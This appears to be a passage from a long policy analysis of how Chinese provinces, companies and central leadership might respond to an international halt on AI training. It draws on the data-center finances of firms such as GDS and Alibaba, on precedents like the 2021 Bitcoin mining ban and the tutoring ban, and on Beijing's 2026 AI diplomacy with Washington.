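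The Party leadership also appoints and removes provincial leaders. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such link in a 2012 study of the Party's Central Committee, where education and ties to top leaders mattered more. Either way, a provincial leader who wants to be promoted has to please Beijing. Yasheng Huang's *Inflation and Investment Controls in China* (1996) argues that this control over careers helped Beijing restrain local investment.

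Much of the everyday bargaining is about money. Provinces keep liaison offices in the capital, and officials call the lobbying 跑部钱进, a pun that sounds like "advance at a run" but means running to the ministries for cash. Provinces want their projects in the five-year plan because that makes land, permits and bank loans easier to get. They also want help with old debts and larger quotas for special-purpose bonds, which the finance ministry divides among them each year. In November 2024 the national legislature let local governments borrow 6 trillion yuan to replace off-budget debt, and the finance ministry set aside another 4 trillion yuan of bond quota for the same purpose.

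The central government can withhold all of these, and some provinces depend on them much more than others. In 2023 the State Council put 12 heavily indebted provinces under limits on new government projects. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, the four remote provinces with computing hubs, were all on the list, though Inner Mongolia said in 2025 that it had come off. In December 2024 the State Council let ten provinces approve their own bond projects. The ten included Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Guangdong, but none of the four remote provinces.

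Provinces could lobby Beijing before it decided on a halt, ask for exemptions or compensation once it had, or enforce the rules loosely afterward. Only lobbying could turn Beijing against an agreement in the way the fifth premise describes. Requests for compensation would make a halt more expensive, and lax enforcement would weaken it after Beijing had signed. Lax enforcement could still prevent an agreement if other governments expected it and refused to sign without inspections that Beijing would not accept.

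### What each province could lose

In the middle case, lost chip income totaled 104 billion yuan over three years. If that loss is split according to the official shares of AI capacity, the east would lose about 58 billion and the west 34 billion. These three-year losses equal roughly 0.08 percent of the eastern region's 2024 output and 0.12 percent of the western region's.

The figure for the western provinces overstates what their governments would lose, because companies from elsewhere, such as VNET, Huawei and China Mobile, own many of the chips. The provinces would lose tax revenue, electricity sales, some jobs and income from their own data centers, which are mostly smaller.

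| Place | Output in 2024, trillion yuan | What a strict halt would threaten | Weight in the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 2.6 | New training campuses, and a use for surplus wind and solar power | No Politburo seat, but a major supplier of coal and electricity |
| Guizhou | 2.3 | A development strategy built on data centers, in a heavily indebted province | No seat, though its former Party secretary Chen Min'er is a member |
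| Gansu | 1.3 | Qingyang's fast-growing cluster | No seat; its own revenue covers under a quarter of its budget |
| Ningxia | 0.6 | Growth at Zhongwei, where much of the business was renting out racks | No seat |
| Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong | 24.5 | Model developers, chip designers and large mixed clusters | All three Party secretaries had seats |

The seats are as of the end of 2022, after the most recent Party congress. The Party secretaries of Tianjin, Chongqing and Xinjiang also sat on the Politburo then. The four remote provinces together produce less than half as much as Guangdong.

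The fourth premise, that losses would fall on provinces with influence, therefore holds mainly for the rich coastal ones. They would lose more money, but they also have more inference customers, and the loss would be small relative to their economies. A poor province would find the same loss harder to absorb and has less influence to resist it. Irene and Nick suggest that poorer provinces may be the biggest losers from East Data West Computing, because the program encouraged them to borrow for data centers that might never fill. They would carry much of that debt with or without a halt.

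Local residents would probably not add much pressure. Data centers in Inner Mongolia face little of the opposition that American ones do, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*. Officials there can promote data centers without upsetting voters or neighbors, but few people would lose their livelihoods if some closed.

### The 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

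The closest precedent is Bitcoin mining, a computing industry that spread through some of the same provinces before Beijing banned it. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. Their computing power is usually measured by hashrate, the number of guesses per second, counted in exahashes (10^18 guesses). A mine needs cheap electricity and a few staff, but no customers or fast network.

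*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at 75.5 percent in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021. Miners moved their machines with the seasons. During the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent. Parts of Sichuan had set up zones where mines could buy surplus hydropower, much as Inner Mongolia now hopes data centers will use its surplus wind power.

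Inner Mongolia was the first to act against cryptocurrency mines. It had missed its energy-saving targets, and in February 2021 it proposed closing all its mines by the end of April. On May 21 a State Council committee on financial stability called for a nationwide crackdown on mining and trading. Energy regulators in Sichuan arranged a meeting to discuss how closures would affect hydropower, but the province got no exemption. It cut off electricity to all its mines at midnight on June 20, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). Inner Mongolia and Qinghai also ordered closures and encouraged residents to report illegal mines.

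The miners bore most of the loss, and Beijing set up no fund to compensate them. They had only weeks to get rid of their machines, and many moved them to the United States and Kazakhstan (Fortune 2021). BIT Mining, a US-listed company, considered itself lucky because it had already planned sites in both countries. The world's hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second on June 27 but had almost recovered by December, which means that much of the equipment kept earning money abroad. Owners could not move the buildings and power connections, and hydropower stations lost a customer for their surplus. Under a global halt, owners of AI chips would gain less by sending them abroad, because the same limits would apply there.

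Mining did not stop in China. Cambridge's data show no Chinese hashrate in July and August 2021, then 30.5 exahashes per second in September, 22 percent of the world total. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a real recovery on that scale within a month as unlikely. Many miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden their location behind foreign servers until they felt safe. They used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites to avoid detection.

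Some miners also had official protection. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and cheap power, and told subordinates to falsify statistics to hide the mining. The Party expelled him in November 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

By October 2025 China was back in third place with 14 percent of world bitcoin mining, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The mining-machine maker Canaan earned 30 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022. A source at a machine maker partly attributed the rebound to a glut of electricity and computing power after cash-strapped local governments overinvested in data centers. Bitcoin mining needs its own type of chip, so the source was probably referring to spare halls and power connections. If so, some capacity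 built for legal computing ended up serving a banned industry.

Central government inspectors were a bigger threat to Bitcoin miners than local officials were. In December 2025 a source told the Bitcoin news site Blockspace that about 100 exahashes per second in Xinjiang was going offline for inspections that the central government had started (*China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*). The actual effect was much smaller, about 20 exahashes per second according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), which traced most of that week's drop in the world's hashrate to North American mining pools.

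*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China at 115 exahashes per second in the third quarter of 2026, or 12.2 percent of the world total. That is 8 percent less than a year earlier, which Philpot attributes to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. It is still almost three times the roughly 40 exahashes that Cambridge's figures imply for January 2022, though newer machines compute more hashes with the same power. If 100 exahashes take between 1.3 and 2 gigawatts, as the estimates in Blockspace suggest, illegal mining in China draws between 1.5 and 2.3 gigawatts, a range that includes the 1.8 gigawatts or so that China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents would need at the world's average efficiency.

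A large training run would be much harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine, because it needs thousands of chips working together. The Bitcoin case is more worrying for a limit like MIRI's, which would cover clusters of just 16 H100-equivalents, because a local official could easily overlook so few chips.

### Steel and coal after 2016

Beijing used money as well as orders to shrink the steel and coal industries. In February 2016 the State Council told the steel industry to cut 100 to 150 million tonnes of yearly capacity within five years. The coal industry had to close about 500 million tonnes of capacity in three to five years and merge another 500 million into fewer mines. Each province signed a commitment to its share of the cuts.

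The government expected 1.8 million workers to lose their jobs, 1.3 million of them in coal. It set up a 100-billion-yuan fund, about 56,000 yuan per worker, mainly to resettle them. Provinces received most of the money according to how much capacity they closed, how many workers they had to resettle and how poor they were. About a fifth was a bonus for closing more than their target.

Unrest strengthened local governments' claims on Beijing. In March 2016, coal miners in Shuangyashan, in the northeast, marched over unpaid wages days after the provincial governor denied that the state coal company owed them any. The governor had to admit the mistake, and the company received more government support.

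The steel industry reached the upper end of its target for closing capacity in 2018, two years early, but output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than a billion in 2020. Provinces chose what to close, and they often chose furnaces that were already shut down. Greenpeace East Asia and the Chinese consultancy Custeel calculated that nearly three quarters of the steel capacity closed in 2016 had been idle, and that operating capacity rose that year because mills restarted other furnaces. Some companies ignored the rules. Late in 2016 the State Council sent investigators to one steel company in Hebei and another in Jiangsu, then punished more than a hundred officials, including a vice governor in each province.

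A shortage can lead Beijing to relax a restriction, as happened with coal. In 2016 the government limited mines to 276 working days a year. Supply fell so quickly that coal prices roughly doubled, and by the autumn Beijing was letting mines produce more. Owners of the surviving mines made large profits. A ban on new AI chips could similarly raise rents for existing clusters and bring growing complaints from their customers.

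### When local resistance works

Local governments did not stop any of these policies, and the coal provinces did not prevent Xi Jinping, the Party leader, from promising in 2020 that China would be carbon neutral by 2060. The coal provinces had more success in the autumn of 2021, when power cuts spread and Beijing told mines to raise output and officials not to retire old energy sources before new ones were ready.

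These cases may make provinces look weaker than they are, because a policy they block early leaves little trace. The property tax is an example. In October 2021 the national legislature authorized a five-year trial in selected cities, but in March 2022 the finance ministry said conditions were not right to expand the trials that year. Nearly every local government depended on selling land, so the coalition against the tax was broad, and falling housing sales were a problem for Beijing too.

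Provinces that want to resist a halt would lack the coal towns' best argument, which was jobs, because data centers employ few people. Qingyang hoped for 30,000 jobs from its entire cluster. The shortage of computing would be a stronger argument, but mainly for adding inference capacity, which most designs for a halt would allow. If provinces argued that a halt would hurt AI as a growth industry everywhere, they could build a coalition more like the one against the property tax, since almost all of them have plans for AI.

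Enforcement would depend on what the agreement measured. Steel provinces could meet a capacity target by closing idle furnaces, and a province could likewise meet a target expressed in exaflops by closing its emptiest computing centers. It would lose little, and training would barely fall. Operations per training run would be a better measure, but inspectors would need access to developers' records as well as the buildings. Beijing's own investigators improved compliance in the steel industry, but they arrived after the cheating had begun.

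### Xi's question about computing power

Xi has complained about the local rush into AI. At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, he said that new projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily put the remark on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Xi also criticized officials who push hasty projects and leave others to face the consequences, according to Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*, which cites the Financial Times.

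The version of the speech that the Party journal Qiushi (2026) published the following January omits the remark. The Chinese text, which Guangxi Medical University (2026) reprinted, keeps a more general instruction that cities build on their own strengths and avoid competing in the same industries. Party journals often edit speeches before printing them, so the omission does not mean that Xi had changed his mind. It may have seemed unwise to single out computing while Beijing was encouraging more of it.

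The complaint fits a wider campaign against excess competition, which officials call "involution" (内卷). The campaign has mainly targeted price wars in industries such as solar panels and electric cars, and the local subsidies that keep weak companies in business. In August 2025 the planning commission applied the idea to AI, warning provinces against disorderly competition and telling them to specialize. A year later *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), a Xinhua article in Global Times, described an AI industry in which each region had a role suited to its advantages.

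A governor who told Xi that a halt would ruin the local computing center would therefore be defending the kind of project Xi had criticized. That weakens the fifth premise for provinces. But Xi objected to provinces copying each other, and did not ask for less computing nationally. Even if Beijing shared none of the provinces' concerns about their centers, it could still refuse a halt because of its own plans for AI.

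### A halt as a rescue

Some provinces might even welcome a halt if it came with money from Beijing. Xi told the Party's discipline commission in January 2026 that local leadership changes would begin that year, so many cities are getting leaders who did not approve the computing centers they now have to pay for. A halt would give those leaders grounds to ask Beijing to share the cost.

A fund as large as the one for steel and coal would nearly cover the 104 billion yuan of chip income lost in the middle case. But about 1.1 million of China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents earn no income in that estimate. If Beijing paid owners by the capacity they closed, as it partly did in steel, and every owner took part, 42 percent of the fund would pay for those chips, even though the halt had cost their owners almost nothing.

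Officials could not count on such help. The finance ministry's stated principle is that Beijing does not bail out local governments, and the 2024 debt package mostly let provinces borrow at lower interest, leaving them still owing the principal. Asking for help would also draw attention to why the data center was empty, and Xi's January speech listed hidden local debt among the matters for closer inspection. A city leader might prefer to let a bank quietly extend the loan.

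Some western provinces would have a better reason to support a limit on unmonitored clusters, because their large sites might receive chips from small centers elsewhere. Inner Mongolia and Gansu might lobby Beijing to join such an agreement if it promised them those chips.

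## Corporate interests in continued training

Companies have a better case to put to Beijing than provinces do, because they own or rent most of the data-center equipment in use, and some make chips that Beijing considers strategic. But their interests differ. A company that sells access to trained models could keep most of its revenue under a cap on training runs, while a chipmaker or data-center builder needs its customers to keep expanding.

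### Companies that sell AI services

Alibaba and Tencent invested almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they and Baidu together did in the second. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan, and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Tencent's capital spending rose more than fivefold to 81.4 billion yuan, and its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion (Now財經, *【騰訊AI燒錢】第3季資本開支飆逾5倍 自由現金流負691億人民幣*).

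Not all of this money buys AI chips. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) attributes part of Alibaba's increase to higher component prices and to ordinary processors for AI agents. Tencent's free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan but would have been 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, so it must have prepaid about 86 billion in three months. The prepayments are for improving its Hy models, running its WorkBuddy agent and serving cloud customers, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Tencent doesn't disclose how much of that is for training. In a halt it could use the computing for inference, but it would have paid shortage prices just as its competitors' training chips became available for other uses.

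Alibaba and Tencent could both absorb the loss from a halt. Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 6.6 percent of its revenue. If 30 percent of that came from customers who were training models, a strict halt would threaten about 2 percent of Alibaba's revenue. Tencent made an operating profit of 59.1 billion yuan in the same quarter, and most of its revenue came from games, social networks and advertising. Tencent reported that its cloud business grew faster partly because it gave more computing to model services and GPU rental. It is therefore already moving chips toward paying customers, as a halt would push it to do.

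A halt might even save Alibaba money in the short run. Its division for AI research and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. Alibaba attributes the growing loss to spending on improving its AI and to the cost of answering Qwen app users. A halt would cut research spending and make the computing for Qwen cheaper.

Shareholders would lose more from a halt than they would expect from the current accounts, because the price they paid for their shares assumed growth. Alibaba sold 80 billion Hong Kong dollars of new shares in August 2026 to fund AI. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, wants cloud revenue from outside customers to exceed $100 billion by 2030. Wu expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and says AI computing pays for itself within three years. If he is right, a halt in 2028 would come after Alibaba had recovered the cost of its 2025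 chips but before it had recovered most of the cost of its newest ones. The company had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments in June 2026, according to 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), so it would not have to sell equipment quickly.

ByteDance publishes no accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company planned to invest 160 billion yuan in 2026, about half of it in AI chips. Because ByteDance rents nearly all its data-center space, it could respond to a halt by using its chips to serve Doubao's users and letting some leases expire. Its landlords would then bear much of the loss on the buildings.

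The state telecom carriers earn most of their income from phone and internet customers. China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, about a quarter of its capital budget and less than 4 percent of its yearly revenue.

Smaller cloud companies have no such cushion. Kingsoft Cloud's revenue grew 40 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of AI. 凤凰网's *金山云收入创5年最快增速，九个月负债多了142亿元，利息把利润吃掉了* (2026) reports an operating profit of only 48 million yuan against interest costs of 205 million. Kingsoft's liabilities rose by 14.2 billion yuan in nine months, to 31.7 billion. If its costs stayed the same, a 1.4 percent fall in revenue would wipe out the operating profit. Even if Kingsoft switched its servers to inference, it could still be in serious trouble if rents fell.

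### Companies that need new orders

Chipmakers depend on other companies adding data-center capacity. If Huawei's AI chip sales are proportional to its 43 percent share of advanced production, it earns roughly 56 billion yuan a year from them, or 6 to 7 percent of its 2024 revenue of 862 billion yuan. Cambricon sells little besides AI chips, so a ban on new ones would end most of its business. Even a halt that allowed chipmaking would hurt both companies, because customers could meet new inference demand with chips freed from training.

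Alibaba has interests on both sides. Its chip unit, T-Head, plans to release a new AI processor in early 2027, and Wu is counting on T-Head's growing output to help turn cash flow positive. A ban on new chips would raise the value of Alibaba's existing servers but make T-Head's factory orders worthless.

The data-center landlords most exposed to a halt are those that have borrowed to build before their tenants move in. By August 2026, VNET had won 862 megawatts of wholesale orders that year, more than the 744 megawatts its wholesale customers were using at the end of June (VNET, 2026). It planned to invest 10 to 12 billion yuan in 2026, about three times its expected adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). It held land and power for more than 4 gigawatts in total.

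VNET's existing leases give it some protection. They have an average of seven years left, according to Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. But VNET would have trouble filling the sites it has yet to build. Much of the risk of empty sites lies with other companies, which publish little. Everlyn and colleagues find that GDS and VNET won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026.

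A halt would hurt builders and their suppliers early because some are already waiting to be paid. GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centers in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion in cash, according to *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026). Suppliers will wait for the other 3.5 billion. Late payment fits the figures better than the explanation a Galaxy Securities manager gave Now財經, that GDS had cut its cash budget because technology companies were building more of their own data centers. GDS had more than twice as much space under construction as a year earlier, and customers had signed for 91 percent of it.

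Range Intelligent, a rival of GDS, takes less risk on demand. It buys servers as well as buildings, but starts a project only once it has a firm order, so its centers are nearly full when they open. Its core profit rose 37 percent in the first half of 2026, while GDS's pretax profit fell 29 percent, according to DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑*. In a halt, though, Range's chips would lose value as well as its buildings.

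### What a drop in new leases would do to GDS

GDS had adjusted EBITDA of 1.41 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 3.8 times its net interest costs of 367 million, according to its *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). It owed 46.1 billion yuan and held 14.9 billion in cash, leaving net debt of 31.2 billion, or 5.5 times a year's adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA was about the same in the third quarter, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026).

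If a halt stopped all new leasing, the area occupied by GDS's customers could still grow by 45 percent, because in June they had signed for 784,802 square meters but were using only 542,236. The table assumes that earnings grow in proportion to occupied area and that interest stays at 4.7 percent of net debt. Finishing the buildings adds 12 billion yuan of debt, equal to GDS's total construction bill for 2026. In the last two rows, GDS stops building after spending half that amount.

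| | Yearly EBITDA, billion yuan | Net debt, billion yuan | Net debt ÷ EBITDA | EBITDA ÷ interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5.6 | 31.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| No new leases; signed customers move in | 8.1 | 43.2 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| No new leases; signed customers stay away | 5.6 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| The same, and revenue falls 10% | 4.4 | 37.2 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

Losing every new lease would barely change GDS's ability to pay its interest, provided that customers who had already signed honored their contracts. If those customers did not move in, revenue from the existing data halls would have to fall by about 31 percent before earnings no longer covered the interest.

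Repaying the debt itself would be harder. GDS had 9.2 billion yuan due within a year, including 4.2 billion in bonds that holders can exchange for shares. METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026) reports that the shares fell nearly 60 percent in 2026, which makes holders less likely to want them. GDS had enough cash to repay all of the debt, but that would leave little for construction. The company was already making a small loss of 5.5 million yuan in the third quarter, according to 中金在线's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026).

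GDS would care most about whether its large tenants still needed the space for inference. It could accept a ceiling on training runs, but it would have good reason to oppose a limit that moved chips to a few monitored sites.

### What executives have said

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the best-known Chinese argument against slowing down in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, Xu argued that American developers have far more computing power, so their models may be advanced enough to show dangers that Chinese developers cannot yet see. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they can perceive the risks too. He added that China had to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

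Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has similarly argued that researchers at American laboratories may see more dangerous behavior because their models are further ahead. That is plausible, but Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Chinese researchers could learn about the dangers from American test results or joint experiments, without first building equally dangerous models. If the danger appeared suddenly, a developer that had sped up to find it would have little time to react. Huawei also sells the chips that faster development would require.

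Xu's argument leaves room for limits later, because the reason for speeding up would disappear if Chinese developers began to see the same problems in their own models or trusted American evidence of them.

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoted an answer from the company's chatbot, Kimi, that abandoning advanced AI out of fear would mean giving up a higher ceiling for human civilization. At the same event, Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. A halt would free Chinese developers from a race in which they have fewer chips, but if it covered all training, it would also keep them behind. A cap on the size of training runs might suit them better, since it would hold back the leaders while Chinese developers caught up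 with smaller runs.

Some Chinese companies have accepted limits in principle. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves, which makes the pledge much weaker than a treaty. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should act as society's defenders, but did not call for a halt.

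In 2023, Baidu's Robin Li made a commercial argument for less training, calling the many competing Chinese foundation models a waste of resources. Li wanted companies to build applications on a few existing models, including Baidu's. A large developer could welcome limits that kept smaller rivals out. The heads of Tencent and ByteDance appear to have taken no public position on a halt.

### How companies reach Beijing

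Chinese companies help write many of the country's technical rules for AI. The industry ministry's AI standards committee, announced in December 2024, has 41 members from universities and companies such as Baidu. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) also uses company engineers to draft its rules for AI services. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the face-recognition company Megvii, joined the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. If Beijing accepted a training limit, bodies like these would probably decide how to count operations and where to draw the line between inference and training. Companies could gain a lot from those decisions without opposing the agreement.

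Meetings with leaders are rarer. In January 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, joined a small group that Premier Li Qiang consulted on the government's annual work report. In February Xi met private entrepreneurs including Liang, Huawei's Ren Zhengfei, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. Jack Ma had largely disappeared from public life after regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, in 2020. Leaders choose whom to invite, so an executive who wants to be invited again has reason to avoid open disagreement.

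State ownership mostly gives Beijing influence over companies. The Party appoints the heads of the three telecom carriers and sometimes moves them from one carrier to another, so their careers don't depend on any one company's profits. A state-backed investor holds 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and can name a director. In chipmaking, ownership also exposes Beijing to losses. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan of capital, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. Huawei and the chip foundries would hardly need to lobby against a ban on new chips, because self-sufficiency in chips is already national policy.

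### The tutoring ban

The 2021 ban on for-profit school tutoring shows how little protection large companies have once Beijing's leaders decide on a policy. The industry had about 124,000 centers, and several tutoring companies were listed in New York. Tencent and Alibaba had invested in two of the largest online tutoring companies, Yuanfudao and Zuoyebang respectively, and ByteDance had its own education business.

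The warnings came over several months. In May 2021 a commission chaired by Xi approved a plan to reduce the burden of homework and tutoring. Regulators fined 15 tutoring companies in June, and on July 24 the Party and government published the rules. Companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education had to become nonprofits. They could not raise money on the stock market, take foreign investment, or teach at weekends or in school holidays.

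When the tutoring rules leaked, TAL Education's shares fell by about 70 percent and New Oriental's by more than half. Days later, a vice chairman of the securities regulator called international banks to calm investors, but Beijing did not change the rules. By February 2022 the number of tutoring centers had fallen by 92 percent. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, said the company had dismissed 60,000 people and lost 80 percent of its revenue. It spent nearly 20 billion yuan on refunds, severance pay and ending leases, and had no rescue fund like the one for steel and coal workers.

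New Oriental recovered by teaching older students, offering classes outside the school curriculum and selling farm produce through live video. Its revenue in the year to May 2024 was slightly higher than in the last year before the ban. Likewise, companies that could switch from training to inference might accept a halt they could not prevent.

AI differs from tutoring in ways that favor the companies. Xi saw tutoring as a burden on families, whereas Beijing sees AI as a source of growth and national strength. Closing tutoring centers did not give foreign rivals an advantage, and Beijing would need assurance that a global halt on AI training would not either.

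### When companies won concessions

Tencent and NetEase, China's largest game companies, did better with their regulator in December 2023. The agency that licenses games published draft rules to limit players' spending, including a ban on daily login rewards. Tencent's shares fell 12 percent that day and NetEase's about 25 percent. The agency promised to listen to the industry and approved 105 new games three days later. Reuters reported that an official responsible for the sector had lost the post, and in January the draft disappeared from the agency's website.

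The game rules were a draft from one agency, released while the leadership was trying to revive a weak economy, whereas the tutoring rules came from the top of the Party. The size of the losses doesn't explain why Beijing treated the two differently, since it had let tutoring companies lose far more of their value.

Companies also won changes to China's first rules on generative AI. The April 2023 draft made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. Companies and legal scholars objected that no developer could comply. The final rules in July required "effective measures" to improve the data and dropped the three-month deadline. They also exempted models that companies did not offer to the public, which left most research and training outside the rules.

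The top leadership would decide on a training halt, as it did on the tutoring ban, so companies would have their best chance to influence the decision before Xi took a position. Afterward, they could still ask for concessions, such as a higher ceiling, an exemption for fine-tuning or state orders for domestic chips. With such concessions, the cloud companies could accept most designs for a halt, but chipmakers, which have the strongest state support, could not accept a ban on production.

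## Beijing's position on limits

Xi has not publicly taken a position on a training halt. In 2026, his government warned that AI could escape human control but firmly rejected American calls to slow down. No Chinese official has named a limit that Beijing would accept.

### The replies of September 2026

Chinese objections to a pause in AI training predate most of the country's AI data centers. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other technology figures called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. Leading Chinese companies rejected the call at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, according to China Daily (2023). Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, said they were "not willing to see a stop or slowdown" and that nobody could reverse the technology once it had advanced.

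Calls for limits returned over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk urged AI companies to slow frontier development. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

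Some later accounts make this reply sound harsher. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American technological supremacy. Xinhua's report of the briefing contains no such charge. The charge appeared two days later in Global Times, a People's Daily tabloid, where Chinese experts said both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and keep the American lead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

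Guo gave a fuller answer on 15 September, when a journalist asked about the American calls and how China assessed the risks, and it left room for limits as long as American companies did not set them. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo put equal emphasis on development and security, and wanted countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. Guo added that no single country or company could find the solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance.

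Guo also announced that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The framework sorts AI risks into categories and recommends technical and regulatory measures, and the new version updates both. The first version, from September 2024, already listed the possibility that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Guo did not describe any cap on training, and the framework's recommendations could not enforce one. A binding cap would need a regulation or a law. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

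China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, in an essay published the same weekend as the American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government worried about that threat is more likely to control who uses AI and what it produces than to cap the number of operations in a training run.

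The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, came closer to the concerns behind a halt in mid-November, when it published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

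### The dialogue with Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Other Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that some thought Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race.

In his July keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called AI governance a global effort and criticized American curbs on technology, according to Ng and Chan in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. The conference also launched WAICO, an international AI organization with 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an initiative to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, with no major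 Western democracy among its members. A general halt would fit badly with WAICO's purpose of spreading AI.

China and the United States held a dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was their first under Trump, but officials from the two countries had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Holding it within the trade talks makes it easier for either side to link AI limits to tariffs or chip exports.

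Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups.

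Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead because of them. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

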